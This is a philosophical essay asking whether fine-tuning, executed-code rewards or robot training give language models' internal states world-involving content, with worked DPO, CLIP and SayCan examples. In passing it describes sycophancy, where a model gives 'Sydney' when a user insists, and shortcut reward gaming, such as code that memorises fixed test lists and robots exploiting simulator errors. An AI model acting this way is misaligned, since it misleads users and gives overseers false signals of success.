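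The analysis carries over most easily to a transformer's starting embeddings, which are also fixed vectors trained to predict text. Umeå University's notice describes the talk as mainly about a simple framework without attention heads or fine-tuning, with a secondary aim of indicating how teleosemantics applies to neural networks more generally. In a transformer, the consumer of an activation is usually a later layer, which may need more specific information than a word's usual contexts. For example, the layers of Othello-GPT that work out legal moves need correct information about who owns each disc. A consumer-based theory can therefore assign a transformer's activations contents that word2vec's vectors lack.

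This does not yet make those contents world-involving. When a pre-trained model completes "The capital of Australia is", the layer that produces the answer needs a state that matches what writers usually put next. The fact that Canberra is the capital helped only because most writers got it right. To find world-involving content in pre-training, a consumer-based theorist would have to identify a layer whose past successes are better explained by facts about the world than by facts about the text.

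## Whether fine-tuning selects for truth or for human approval

In fine-tuning, the second phase of training, a person who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital can correct a model that learned "Sydney" from its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their most straightforward argument for premise 2 on this phase. They argue that fine-tuning keeps some internal states because those states help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

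### The argument from fine-tuning

The best-known fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Coelho Mollo and Millière described it in 2023, engineers start with prompts that could draw bad answers, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with only one true answer. The model answers each prompt several times, and workers rank the answers by explicit norms, typically including honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. Engineers use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

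Suppose an internal state carries information about which city is Australia's capital, and this makes the model more likely to answer "Canberra". If human raters rank answers by truth, training strengthens the weights that produce the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the state acquires the function of carrying that information. They limit this conclusion to domains where the tuning emphasised factual accuracy.

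They think helpfulness and harmlessness are arguably world-involving too, since advice helps someone only if it works. But a worker usually judges advice about a dripping tap by reading it, before anyone has tried it, so the ranking depends on whether the advice looks helpful. Factual accuracy, which they consider the clearest case, is less open to this problem because workers can look up the facts.

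### One preference, step by step

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the argument with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which does without a reward model. They imagine judges who rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. For each pair of answers, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]).

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for developers, suggests starting with a β of 0.1 and describes higher values as more conservative.

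Suppose the frozen copy gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 each, and a judge prefers "Canberra". At the start, the model is identical to the copy, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Training then raises "Canberra" to 0.45 and lowers "Sydney" to 0.15. The ratios become 1.5 and 0.5, and the difference between their logarithms is log 3, about 1.10. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.11, σ(0.11) is about 0.527, and the loss is about 0.640.

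The location of Australia's parliament affects this calculation only through the label, because it influenced which answer the judge preferred. If the judge had preferred "Sydney", moving the two probabilities the other way would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

A defender also can't fill the gap by pointing out that the engineers *wanted* true answers, since teleosemantics doesn't let functions depend on anyone's intentions. The instructions given to judges matter only if they change what the judges do, which can strengthen the connection between facts and labels.

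### What raters reward

Real judges respond to more than truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF and DPO can reinforce hallucinations (plausible statements that are false) when judges reward fluency and confidence over correctness. The paper's version of DPO labels each answer as factually correct or incorrect, and reverses the judge's preference if the judge chose an incorrect answer over a correct one. A polished paragraph that gives Sydney as Australia's capital would then lose to a clumsy one that gives Canberra.

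The label also covers a whole answer, which may mix truth and falsehood. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its sentences, each given the text before it, so training on the answer's probability affects every sentence. If the preferred answer has four true sentences and one false one, while the rejected answer has two true sentences and three false ones, ordinary DPO reinforces the false sentence in the preferred answer and penalises the two true sentences in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO*, a method published in 2025, removes these misdirected training signals by using a separate program to classify each sentence as true or false. The labels then depend on how that program classifies sentences.

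Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, is a more serious problem for the argument. Research has found that people, and the reward models that learn from their preferences, often favour answers that match the user's beliefs over accurate ones. Agreement with the user is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Training on such preferences therefore rewards an internal state for tracking the user's opinion.

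A sycophantic model may still have a state that tracks the facts. It might answer "Canberra" when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" once the user claims to be sure it is Sydney. The first answer is evidence that the model carries the right information, and the switch shows that the user's opinion can outweigh that information. But sycophancy does undermine any general inference from "training rewarded this state" to "training rewarded it for helping to produce true answers". A defender of the teleosemantic argument has to make that case for particular topics and kinds of rating.

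### Facts or beliefs about the facts

Even judges who care only about truth have to go by what they believe. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, builds its objection on the history of selection. It argues that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, much as Mallory concludes about word embeddings. Fine-tuning then redirects the states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of a model's outputs. (The paper also argues that a system could understand things without representing the world.)

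Suppose conscientious raters choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions. They prefer the true answer to 95 of them. On the other five they prefer the false answer because they share popular misconceptions, such as the idea that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A state that tracks the facts leads to the preferred answer 95 times, while a state that tracks the raters' beliefs leads to it all 100 times. The two states differ only on the five questions the raters get wrong, and those questions favour tracking the raters' beliefs.

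A consumer-based theory seems to support the objection. For Papineau, a vervet monkey's leopard alarm is true if running up a tree would help, which depends on whether there is a leopard, not on what any monkey believes. In fine-tuning, an answer succeeds if the rater prefers it, which depends on what the rater believes. A true answer is therefore sure to succeed only on questions that the rater gets right.

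The result changes if the raters' mistakes are random. If they know all the answers but press the wrong button 5 percent of the time, nothing predicts which answers they will get wrong, so no state could track their errors. A model that imitated them by giving five false answers at random out of 100 would match their labels 90.5 times on average, while a model that tracked the facts would match them 95 times. Misconceptions, unlike random errors, push training away from the truth, and a model can learn them from what people write.

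A better reply for the defender is that a model could earn all 100 rewards by combining two states, one that tracks the facts and one that marks the topics on which people are usually wrong. Training would keep the fact-tracking state because it contributes to the total, even though following it alone would earn only 95 rewards. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes this kind of arrangement more plausible. It describes fine-tuning as aiming at text that is "in some sense desirable", but suggests that because tracking truth is useful in so many contexts, models may represent whether sentences are true.

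Researchers could train a model with raters who make known, systematic mistakes, to test whether it has one state that tracks the facts and another that reverses the answers where raters are wrong. If probes still found the correct answers, and interventions showed that a separate state reversed them only on the topics the raters got wrong, the model would have both states. If the mistaken answers had replaced the correct ones, the case for fact-tracking would be weaker. Finding both states would show that the fact-tracking state doesn't represent those particular raters' beliefs, but a critic could still say that it represents what well-informed people believe.

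### Learning through a human judge

Cojocariu rejects the argument from fine-tuning on more general grounds. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, whose states evolution selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing. Language models, he argues, are selected for linguistic adequacy, and their connection to the world comes from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model represents the world.

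Yet a person can administer the rewards without becoming what the learner's states are about. A trainer might teach a dog to find truffles by giving it a biscuit whenever she believes it has found one. She could have ruined the training by rewarding the dog for pebbles, but it is still natural to say that the trained dog's state represents truffles. So neither dependence on a human judge nor the possibility of distortion is enough to show that a learner's states fail to represent the world. Teleosemantics doesn't require a guarantee against error, since an experimenter can mislead a frog with pellets.

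Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, makes a related comparison between language models and a PID controller, a feedback device that can hold an oven at a chosen temperature. People tune both and judge whether each succeeds, so he asks how they differ. A teleosemanticist may not need to find a difference. If engineers kept a controller's internal state because it carried information about the oven's temperature, the theory can allow that the state represents temperature, though this is a very modest achievement.

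But the dog smells truffles directly, and the controller has a sensor. Before the biscuit arrives, the dog may have no clue to what its trainer believes. A text-only model gets its information about Canberra from what people have written, which carries information about their beliefs at least as directly as it does about the city. The model could therefore be more like Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was responding to slight, unconscious movements by his questioners, and he failed when they didn't know the answer.

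This difference makes the objection from human beliefs stronger for language models than for trained animals. The objection applies most clearly to topics on which human error is widespread and predictable from text. Where people rarely make the same mistake, or where raters check each answer against a measurement or a record, training is much less likely to select a state that tracks human beliefs over one that tracks the facts.

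The objection might also imply the conclusion it is meant to block. A rater's belief is a state of a person, so an internal state that represented it would refer to something outside language. It is harder to say whether that internal state would also refer to Canberra. The sentence "The raters believe that Canberra is the capital" refers to both the raters and the city, but if a brain scanner flashed whenever someone believed that Canberra was the capital, the flash need not refer to Canberra. If the internal state represents only the *expression* of beliefs in text and ratings, as the wording in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* may suggest, it is less clear that it refers to anything outside language.

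### Rewards without human raters

Engineers also train models on tasks where a program decides the reward. For example, a model may have to write code that sorts a list of numbers. The training system runs the code on several lists and checks that each output contains the same numbers in the right order. If an expert wrongly predicted that the code would fail, the reward would not change. A model would get less reward if its internal state tracked such mistaken opinions than if it tracked what the code does.

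The objection from human beliefs largely fails for this kind of training. A running program is a physical process in a computer, and its result affects the model's weights without anyone having to describe it in words. This connects the model to events outside its training text, and training can favour states that carry information about those events.

People still write the tests, so their beliefs can affect what training rewards. Suppose the code has to report whether a year is a leap year. The year 1900 was not, because a century year must be divisible by 400 to be a leap year. If whoever wrote the test forgot this rule and listed 1900 as a leap year, training would reward the wrong result. The sorting test avoids this problem because it checks the output directly instead of comparing it with an answer someone supplied in advance.

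A test can also reward code that doesn't do the job. If a sorting test uses the same five lists every time, code that merely stores the five sorted lists will pass. Training could then select for tracking the test rather than whether the code sorts. Using new lists for each attempt would make this shortcut useless, just as new passages in pre-training make memorisation less useful.

Rewarding a model for correct proofs leaves less room for human error but connects the model to less of the world. A proof checker is a program that verifies whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People choose the axioms and state the theorem, but their opinions don't decide whether the proof passes. However, success depends on whether a sequence of symbols obeys the rules, so the case resembles Othello-GPT's training on synthetic games. Some philosophers hold that mathematical statements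 refer to numbers, which exist independently of language. But numbers are usually thought to have no causes or effects, and the argument requires a causal-informational relation. The checker's activity does have effects, so a model's internal state could refer to that, but most people wouldn't say the proof is about the checker's activity.

Executed code therefore provides the best case for a world-involving function that does not depend on a rater's beliefs. The case is narrow, because rewards for sorting lists cannot by themselves give the activation at "Lisbon" the function of tracking a city. To extend the approach, a model could be trained to forecast tomorrow's temperature in Lisbon and scored against a thermometer. A critic might say that the resulting state represented only thermometer readings, but by that standard meteorologists who study the upper atmosphere through instruments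 would represent only their instruments. If the model had no way to predict the thermometer's errors, there would be little reason to prefer the critic's interpretation.

### Whether fine-tuning is too marginal

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too small a part of training to determine whether a model's states are about anything. He calls it a "relatively marginal procedure" that improves performance on specific tasks, and attributes to pre-training the impressive performance that leads people to ask whether language models' states have content. He therefore finds it odd to say that the answer depends on fine-tuning, which contributes so little to that performance.

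Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that their critic confuses the question of why a model produces impressive text with the question of why its states refer to things. Many simple organisms have states with intrinsic meaning, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without such states. Fine-tuning could change performance only slightly and still introduce a standard of success that depends on the world.

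This reply is sound, though limited. Teleosemantics sets no minimum on how much of a system's ability a selection process must explain. It has also become less accurate to call fine-tuning marginal, since Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that it is increasingly central to what models can do. And a critic who accepts Grindrod's objection will find it hard to accept the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* as well, because a procedure too marginal to direct states towards the world would presumably be too marginal to redirect them towards human beliefs.

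Still, a brief phase of fine-tuning may give functions to only a few states. After pre-training, a model might already have separate states for "the capital is Canberra" and "people often say Sydney", and a preference for true answers might only increase the first state's influence on the output. Garson and Papineau's account, on which functions can come from persisting better than a rival, could count that as selection of the first state. But other states may stay unchanged through fine-tuning because no preference depended on them. Surviving in this way gives them no new function, so any content they have must come from pre-training.

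Grindrod's worry also raises the same difficulty as Lucky Pre-Training. If fine-tuning gave the activation at "Lisbon" the function of tracking the city without changing what the activation does, the activation's reference to the city would explain none of the abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

### When a false answer is a misrepresentation

In their 2023 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière said that a fine-tuned model misrepresents when its output is at odds with the facts, because it has failed to perform one of its functions. In the rewritten paper, they compare internal states with the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex, which misrepresent when they fire with no edge present or fail to fire when there is one. A model can therefore hallucinate occasionally and still have internal states that refer to the world.

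However, a model can give a false answer even when its internal state is correct. The model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45 and "Sydney" 0.15 will print "Sydney" about 15 times in 100 if the program picks answers by their probabilities. Nothing inside the model needs to change for this to happen. A sycophantic model might also have a state that correctly encodes Canberra but print "Sydney" because the user's opinion outweighed it. In both cases the printed answer would be false, but the state that tracks the capital would not have misrepresented anything. Researchers would need probes and interventions to tell these cases from one in which the state itself encoded Sydney.

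Whether a state is in error also depends on which function training gave it. The table covers a state that encodes one of the two cities as Australia's capital.

| Raters believe | State encodes | If its function is to track the facts | If its function is to track raters' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Correct | Correct |
| Canberra | Sydney | Error | Error |
| Sydney | Canberra | Correct | Error |
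| Sydney | Sydney | Error | Correct |

The theories disagree in the last two rows. If the state's function is to track raters' beliefs, and the raters wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, then a state that leads to the true answer misrepresents and one that leads to the false answer is correct. A defender of fact-tracking can use this perverse-sounding result as an argument against the belief-tracking interpretation, but only if there is independent evidence that the model's states respond to the facts when the facts and the raters' beliefs diverge.

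*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* regards hallucinations as consistent with the view that language models do not represent the world, but they are equally consistent with the view that models represent it and make mistakes. A high error rate doesn't show which view is right either, since the vervets' eagle alarms represent eagles even though many of them are false.

Some falsehoods are not errors on any of these accounts. If a user asks for a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that writes one has done what the user wanted. If a model invents a founding date for an obscure village, the falsehood is a misrepresentation only if some state had the function of tracking such dates. If fine-tuning never rewarded accuracy about anything similar, that function would have to come from pre-training, or from a more general function of tracking facts that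 extends to topics the raters never saw.

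## Whether reference needs senses or a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that image input and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their view, a model that can process photographs of Canberra is not for that reason better placed to refer to the city than one trained only on text. Neither is necessary if a text-only model can acquire world-involving functions, as they argue it does through fine-tuning. To show that neither is sufficient, they describe systems that take images as input or have bodies but whose training, they think, selected no states for tracking the world.

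### Matching pictures with captions

One of these systems is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for a text. Training takes a batch of pairs and adjusts both networks so that each image's vector is more similar to the vector of its own text than to any other. For image i, the loss is

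−log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)),

where s_ij is the scaled similarity between image i and text j. Each text has a corresponding loss. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and a photograph of a dog scores 3 with "our puppy at the beach" and 1 with "a tram in Lisbon". The right caption then gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e), or about 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. The real batches contained 32,768 pairs.

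Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer, because training rewards CLIP only for matching images with captions. If someone captions a photograph of a fox "my cat", training rewards CLIP for matching the two. Training also gives little reward for distinctions that aren't needed for matching. If only one caption in the batch mentions a dog and a postman, CLIP can match that caption to its image without distinguishing "dog bites postman" from "postman bites dog".

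Still, the case for CLIP is stronger than they allow. A photograph and its caption usually go together because the same thing caused both. For example, a dog reflects light into the camera and prompts its owner to write "puppy". Tracking dogs is therefore an efficient way to match many pictures with captions, so anyone who accepts that pre-training gave Othello-GPT states about a board should take CLIP at least as seriously. The same difficulty arises, however, because a state that tracked dog-like patterns of pixels, and how people caption them, would match the pairs equally well.

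Other vision-language models attach an image network to an existing language model. In Flamingo (2022), training adjusts the layers that connect the two but leaves the language model's weights frozen. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model keeps whatever reference it got from text and gains none from the images. This follows from their theory, since training can't select among weights it never changes. The connecting layers do change, but only in ways that help the language model produce the right text about a picture, so the same question arises for them as for CLIP.

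Fine-tuning the whole model on human preferences would make more difference. Raters can count the dogs in a photograph, so shared misconceptions are less likely to affect their ratings than when they judge an answer about the Great Wall of China.

### A language model attached to a robot

SayCan uses a language model to plan a kitchen robot's actions. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, designed it because a language model asked to help with a spill might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. Each of the robot's skills has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". The language model estimates how likely each description is to be the right next step. Separate networks, called value functions, estimate how likely each skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. The system multiplies the two estimates, carries out the skill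 with the highest product and repeats.

Suppose someone asks a robot for an apple when none is in view. The language model might score "pick up the apple" at 0.6 and "find an apple" at 0.3, while the value functions score them at 0.1 and 0.9. The robot multiplies the two scores for each action, which gives 0.06 and 0.27, so it goes to look for an apple.

Ahn and colleagues describe this as grounding the language model in the world, and report that it nearly doubled performance compared with ungrounded versions. But they only prompted the language model and read its probabilities. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model's weights, so they could not give the model's internal states new functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to what those states refer to.

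SayCan's value functions, unlike its language model, may contain states that refer to cans. They were trained to predict a reward, which was 1 if the robot carried out the command and 0 if it didn't, and at least two of three people watching a video had to agree that it had succeeded. A state that tracked whether a can was within reach would help to predict this reward. The engineers used a simulator for some of this training, so some of the cans may have existed only in a computer. The example shows that attaching a body to a language model doesn't give the language model's states reference, even if other parts of the robot have states that refer.

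*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a similar case in which Gemini 2.0, a model that takes images and text, controls a robot by writing code. It needed no fine-tuning on robot-action data, so this control did not depend on new selection of its states either.

### Robots that learn from results

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a series of robot commands, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a special type of language. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such models more promising than CLIP or SayCan because their training "couples perception, action, and success".

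This is truer of some of these models than of others. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), engineers typically use recorded demonstrations to train these models to predict the demonstrator's actions from the images and the instruction. This resembles next-token prediction. If the demonstrator fumbled a cup, reproducing the fumble would lower the loss. Engineers can leave out failed demonstrations, but *Failing Forward* (2026) notes that a model trained only on successful actions often can't recover from mistakes.

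Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, trained a robot model on the results of its own attempts as well. Each step of an attempt earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. A value function learns to predict the total reward still to come, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of action is

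reward during the stretch + predicted reward afterwards − predicted reward before.

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts −60. Ten steps later the cup is in place and the prediction is −40, so the advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = 10. If the robot had dropped the cup and the prediction had fallen to −90, the advantage would have been −40. The model then trains on the recorded actions again, each labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is working, engineers give the model the positive label so that it produces the kind of action that went well.

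This method more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One of the tasks was to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up. An internal state that carried information about which way the collar faced would help the robot succeed, and training would tend to strengthen the weights that produced it. Such a state would be a good candidate for referring to something in the world, but Amin and colleagues measured the robot's performance, so finding the state would still require probes and interventions.

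People decide whether each attempt succeeded, so their mistakes can still affect training. But they judge the folded shirt itself rather than a sentence about it, and the number of steps doesn't depend on their opinion. The connection to results is looser in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where one model produces both the actions and the rewards. Its success rate on four physical tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 percent within 200 attempts, but errors in its scoring could still lead training to favour actions that only seem successful. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a related danger, that robots practising in a learned simulation can exploit its errors. Success in simulation therefore can't replace measurements of physical results.

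The design of the network also affects which states training on action can select. In Amin and colleagues' model, a part called the action expert produces the robot's movements using activations from a larger vision-language model. Training prevents the action expert's errors from changing the larger model, but the larger model also learns to predict a simplified code for the same actions, so training on action still shapes its states. Without this prediction task, the larger model would be in much the same position as SayCan's planner. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) takes a more direct approach, adjusting both parts of its model to raise the success rate.

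### Harnad's reply

Harnad replied to the 2023 version of the argument in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), though he says he had only skimmed the paper. He accepts that people learn most words through other words. He and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But people must ground those first words directly, which for Harnad means being able to recognise and handle the things they refer to. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they already have enough words grounded in their own experience. A text-only model has none, so on Harnad's view it can only connect words to other words.

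Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that sensory states need grounding as much as words do. This works against anyone who thinks that linking words to images is enough. But Harnad requires that a system be able to deal with actual apples, which takes more than linking the word "apple" to pictures of them.

A teleosemanticist can reply that the ability makes a state refer to apples because past success with apples explains why the state persists. Seeing and handling things is then one way to acquire the right history, and there may be others. Harnad's argument shows that some states must be connected to the world without depending on the meanings of other words, but not that only senses and limbs can provide the connection. If rewarding true answers connects a model's states to the facts, their meaning doesn't depend only on other words, even though the model has no body. But Harnad's demand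 is much harder to resist if the reward selects only for what people say or believe.

Rewards from executed code complicate Harnad's requirement, because a physical event determines the reward even though the model has no camera or limbs. Harnad could count the channel that reports the result as a simple sense, but then a language model without a robot body could meet part of his requirement. He would still want much more. He says he would not believe that even a robot meant what it said unless it could match, or nearly match, what people can do over a lifetime, which is a standard for understanding and far higher than the one teleosemantics applies to frogs.

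### Feeding, fleeing and language

Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera to a language model isn't enough. He argues that teleosemantics suits animals selected for feeding and fleeing, but not language models, because they differ in three ways. A frog's states developed through contact with the world, its own needs set the standard of success, and its survival depended on meeting that standard. A language model trains on text, its standard comes from human raters, and it succeeds by producing suitable language. Cojocariu infers that teleosemantics always required selection to involve contact between the organism and the things its states carry information about, but nobody noticed this condition because animals meet it automatically.

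The theory's origins don't limit it to animals unless one of these differences matters to reference. Borrowing a standard doesn't seem to matter, since a truffle dog gets its standard from its trainer and its states can still represent truffles. Survival doesn't seem essential either, because on Shea's theory an animal can acquire functions by learning from feedback even if its life doesn't depend on what it learns. Contact with the world is the most plausible requirement of the three. Robots that learn from physical results meet it, while a text-only model has at best indirect contact through its raters.

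Cojocariu supports this requirement by distinguishing causal coupling from causal ancestry. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, since it stops firing when the fly goes away. A language model's states about fire descend from people's encounters with fires, but no fire controls them now. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars, where going outside without protection is fatal. The settlers' use of words like "outside" and "heavy" changes with their new surroundings, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air.

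The example shows that the model's information is out of date, but not that its states never referred to anything. A frog moved to a pond full of pellets would keep snapping at them, and many teleosemanticists would say it was misrepresenting them as food. Reference in general also can't require current interaction with the thing referred to, since people can think about Aristotle.

Cojocariu also thinks that a learner must encounter things one after another from its own place in the world. Training on large batches of data does not provide this, even if the data include images. Amin and colleagues' robot encounters cups one at a time, but its weights change only between rounds of data collection. That delay shouldn't trouble a teleosemanticist, because a frog's inherited detector changes only between generations. Cojocariu's requirement comes from his own view that grounding consists in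 an organism's lived experience, and that teleosemantics merely redescribes it. If he is right, teleosemantics fails to explain grounding in both frogs and language models.

### Which part of a system has the content

Many current systems combine a language model with a search tool, stored notes and the ability to run code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the language model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a series of tool calls. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories and functions.

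Suppose an assistant looks up the weather in Lisbon, saves the note "raining" and later uses it to answer a question. The note carries information about Lisbon, but no selection process kept that particular note. It may still have what Millikan calls a derived function. If training rewarded the model for saving and using accurate notes, a new note has the function of matching the weather it reports, just as a chameleon's new colour has the function of matching its surroundings. If engineers added the notes after training, any function would have to come from the model's more general ability to use text. The same question arises for robots. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence, the company behind Amin and colleagues' model, announced that it had given its models short-term and long-term memory.

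The robot model described earlier is a clearer case. Before the robot moves, the larger vision-language model writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and the action expert's movements depend on that description. On a consumer-based theory, the vision-language model is the producer and the action expert is the consumer. If training kept this arrangement because it helped the robot handle cups, the phrase can have content inside the robot even if no person reads it. That content is mainly an instruction, but it is still about a cup.

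When engineers replace a component, it becomes harder to tell which history gives a system's internal states their functions. Ahn and colleagues improved SayCan by giving it a better language model. The new model had played no part in the robot's earlier successes, so those successes could not have given the model's internal states any functions. If the engineers kept the new combination because it worked better, the combination might acquire a function, but that would not show that any particular activation in the language model had the function of tracking cups.

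## Rival accounts of how a language model could refer

From its first day, SayCan's replacement language model had the function of planning the robot's work, although no history of selection had given it that function. Some philosophers therefore derive a model's functions from what people use it for. Others explain reference by a similarity in structure between the model and the world, or by the model's place in a community of speakers. Premise 3 would be much less appealing if one of these accounts explained reference better than selection does.

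### Functions from human purposes

A clockmaker fits a spring to drive the hands, and that intention gives the spring its function even if the clock never runs. Nobody designs an activation in a language model to track Lisbon. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the parts do.

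The paper replies that people's intentions for a whole system can give functions to parts they know nothing about. A system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component then has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to X. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, and one of the chatbot's activations helps by carrying information about Lisbon. The activation then has the function of carrying that information, regardless of how engineers trained the model.

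The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming those structures.

This answers Hurshman, but a selected-effects theorist can accept the example too. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because earlier harbours made with it had lasted, the minerals had the selection history the theory requires. The two accounts differ on the first batch. If its makers intended it for a harbour, its minerals had a deployment function at once, but no selected-effects function. On the deployment account, Swamp LLM, the chance duplicate of a trained model, would likewise acquire functions as soon as someone used it to answer questions.

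Deployment functions leave room for error because the system is *supposed* to do something. What philosophers call role functions do not, because they are a part's contribution to some capacity of the whole. An activation that makes a chatbot agree with its users contributes to the chatbot's sycophancy, but nothing has gone wrong if it stops doing so. Deployment functions also apply naturally to a state that encodes Sydney as Australia's capital because the raters believed it. If people now use the model to get facts, and states of this kind help by tracking facts, the state is in error, whatever training selected it to track.

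The paper's main argument for its account comes from interpretability research, which investigates how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field want to predict failures and build models that serve people better. The paper calls these concerns "largely ahistorical" because they are about how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from what training rewarded.

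That is a fair description of much of the work, including the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT, which examined a finished network. But training history can also help predict failures. An engineer who knows that raters rewarded agreement has reason to expect a chatbot to give in when a user insists on Sydney. The engineer would not have this reason if they knew only that the company deployed the chatbot to answer accurately.

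Deployment functions also leave open which link in a causal chain a state represents. An activation may help to answer questions about Lisbon by carrying information about the city, or by carrying information about what people write about it, which is mostly accurate. The user's purpose makes true answers the standard for the whole system, but both descriptions of what the activation does fit that standard. The frog example raises the same problem, because the frog's state could represent either a fly or a speck.

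A further oddity arises because one model can serve several purposes at once. A traveller might use it to learn facts about Australia while a sociologist uses it to simulate what ordinary people believe. The same activation encoding Sydney could then be a mistake for the traveller and correct for the sociologist, though nothing inside the model differs.

Harnad would probably call this kind of content extrinsic. This is less clear than it is for his book, because readers give the book's symbols their meanings, whereas users give a chatbot only a task. Still, deployment functions depend on people's purposes, so they can't explain representation in general, though they could belong to a theory of artifacts that takes human thought as given.

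### Similarity in structure

Take five coins of different weights and five cities at different latitudes. Pair the lightest coin with the southernmost city, the next lightest with the next city north, and so on. One coin is then heavier than another exactly when its city is further north. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence, a mapping f that preserves a pattern of relations:

if a stands in relation R to b, then f(a) stands in relation S to f(b).

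Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it. The system must use the internal relations, and their match with the world must help explain its success. Suppose the order of five coins by weight happens to match the order of five cities from south to north. The coins don't represent the cities, and they match five mountains of different heights just as well. A driver who lined up the coins by weight to plan a trip from south to north would be exploiting the correspondence.

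The best-known biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite one another strongly. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the rat stays still, and use the connections between cells to find the shortest path.

The approach is attractive for text-only models because it doesn't require a state to occur when the thing it represents is present. Williams considers this requirement a serious hurdle for accounts based on correlation, since people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional. He describes how Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a three-dimensional colour coordinate system. Words for similar colours tended to produce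 similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had learned only from text.

A model's match with colours could instead be a side effect of its match with patterns in text. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, so patterns of word use may mirror the relations among colours, and the model could be exploiting its correspondence with those patterns. Williams therefore asks two questions about any correspondence that researchers find.

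One question is whether the model's processing responds to the internal relation at all. No process in the brain responds to any slight differences in hue between neurons, for example, even though one could pair those hues with something in the world. Language models do seem to respond to some relations between vectors. In an experiment Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave models a question and answer about the capital of France, then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a particular vector, which changed the predicted answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", the prediction moved towards "Beijing".

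Suppose, using made-up numbers, that France is at (1, 2), Paris at (4, 3) and Poland at (2, 5). The step from France to Paris is (3, 1), and the same step from Poland leads to (5, 6), where Warsaw would be. Williams admits that this account, in which the model calculates one step and applies it again, is partly speculative. The intervention often raised the right city's rank without making it the top answer, and it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

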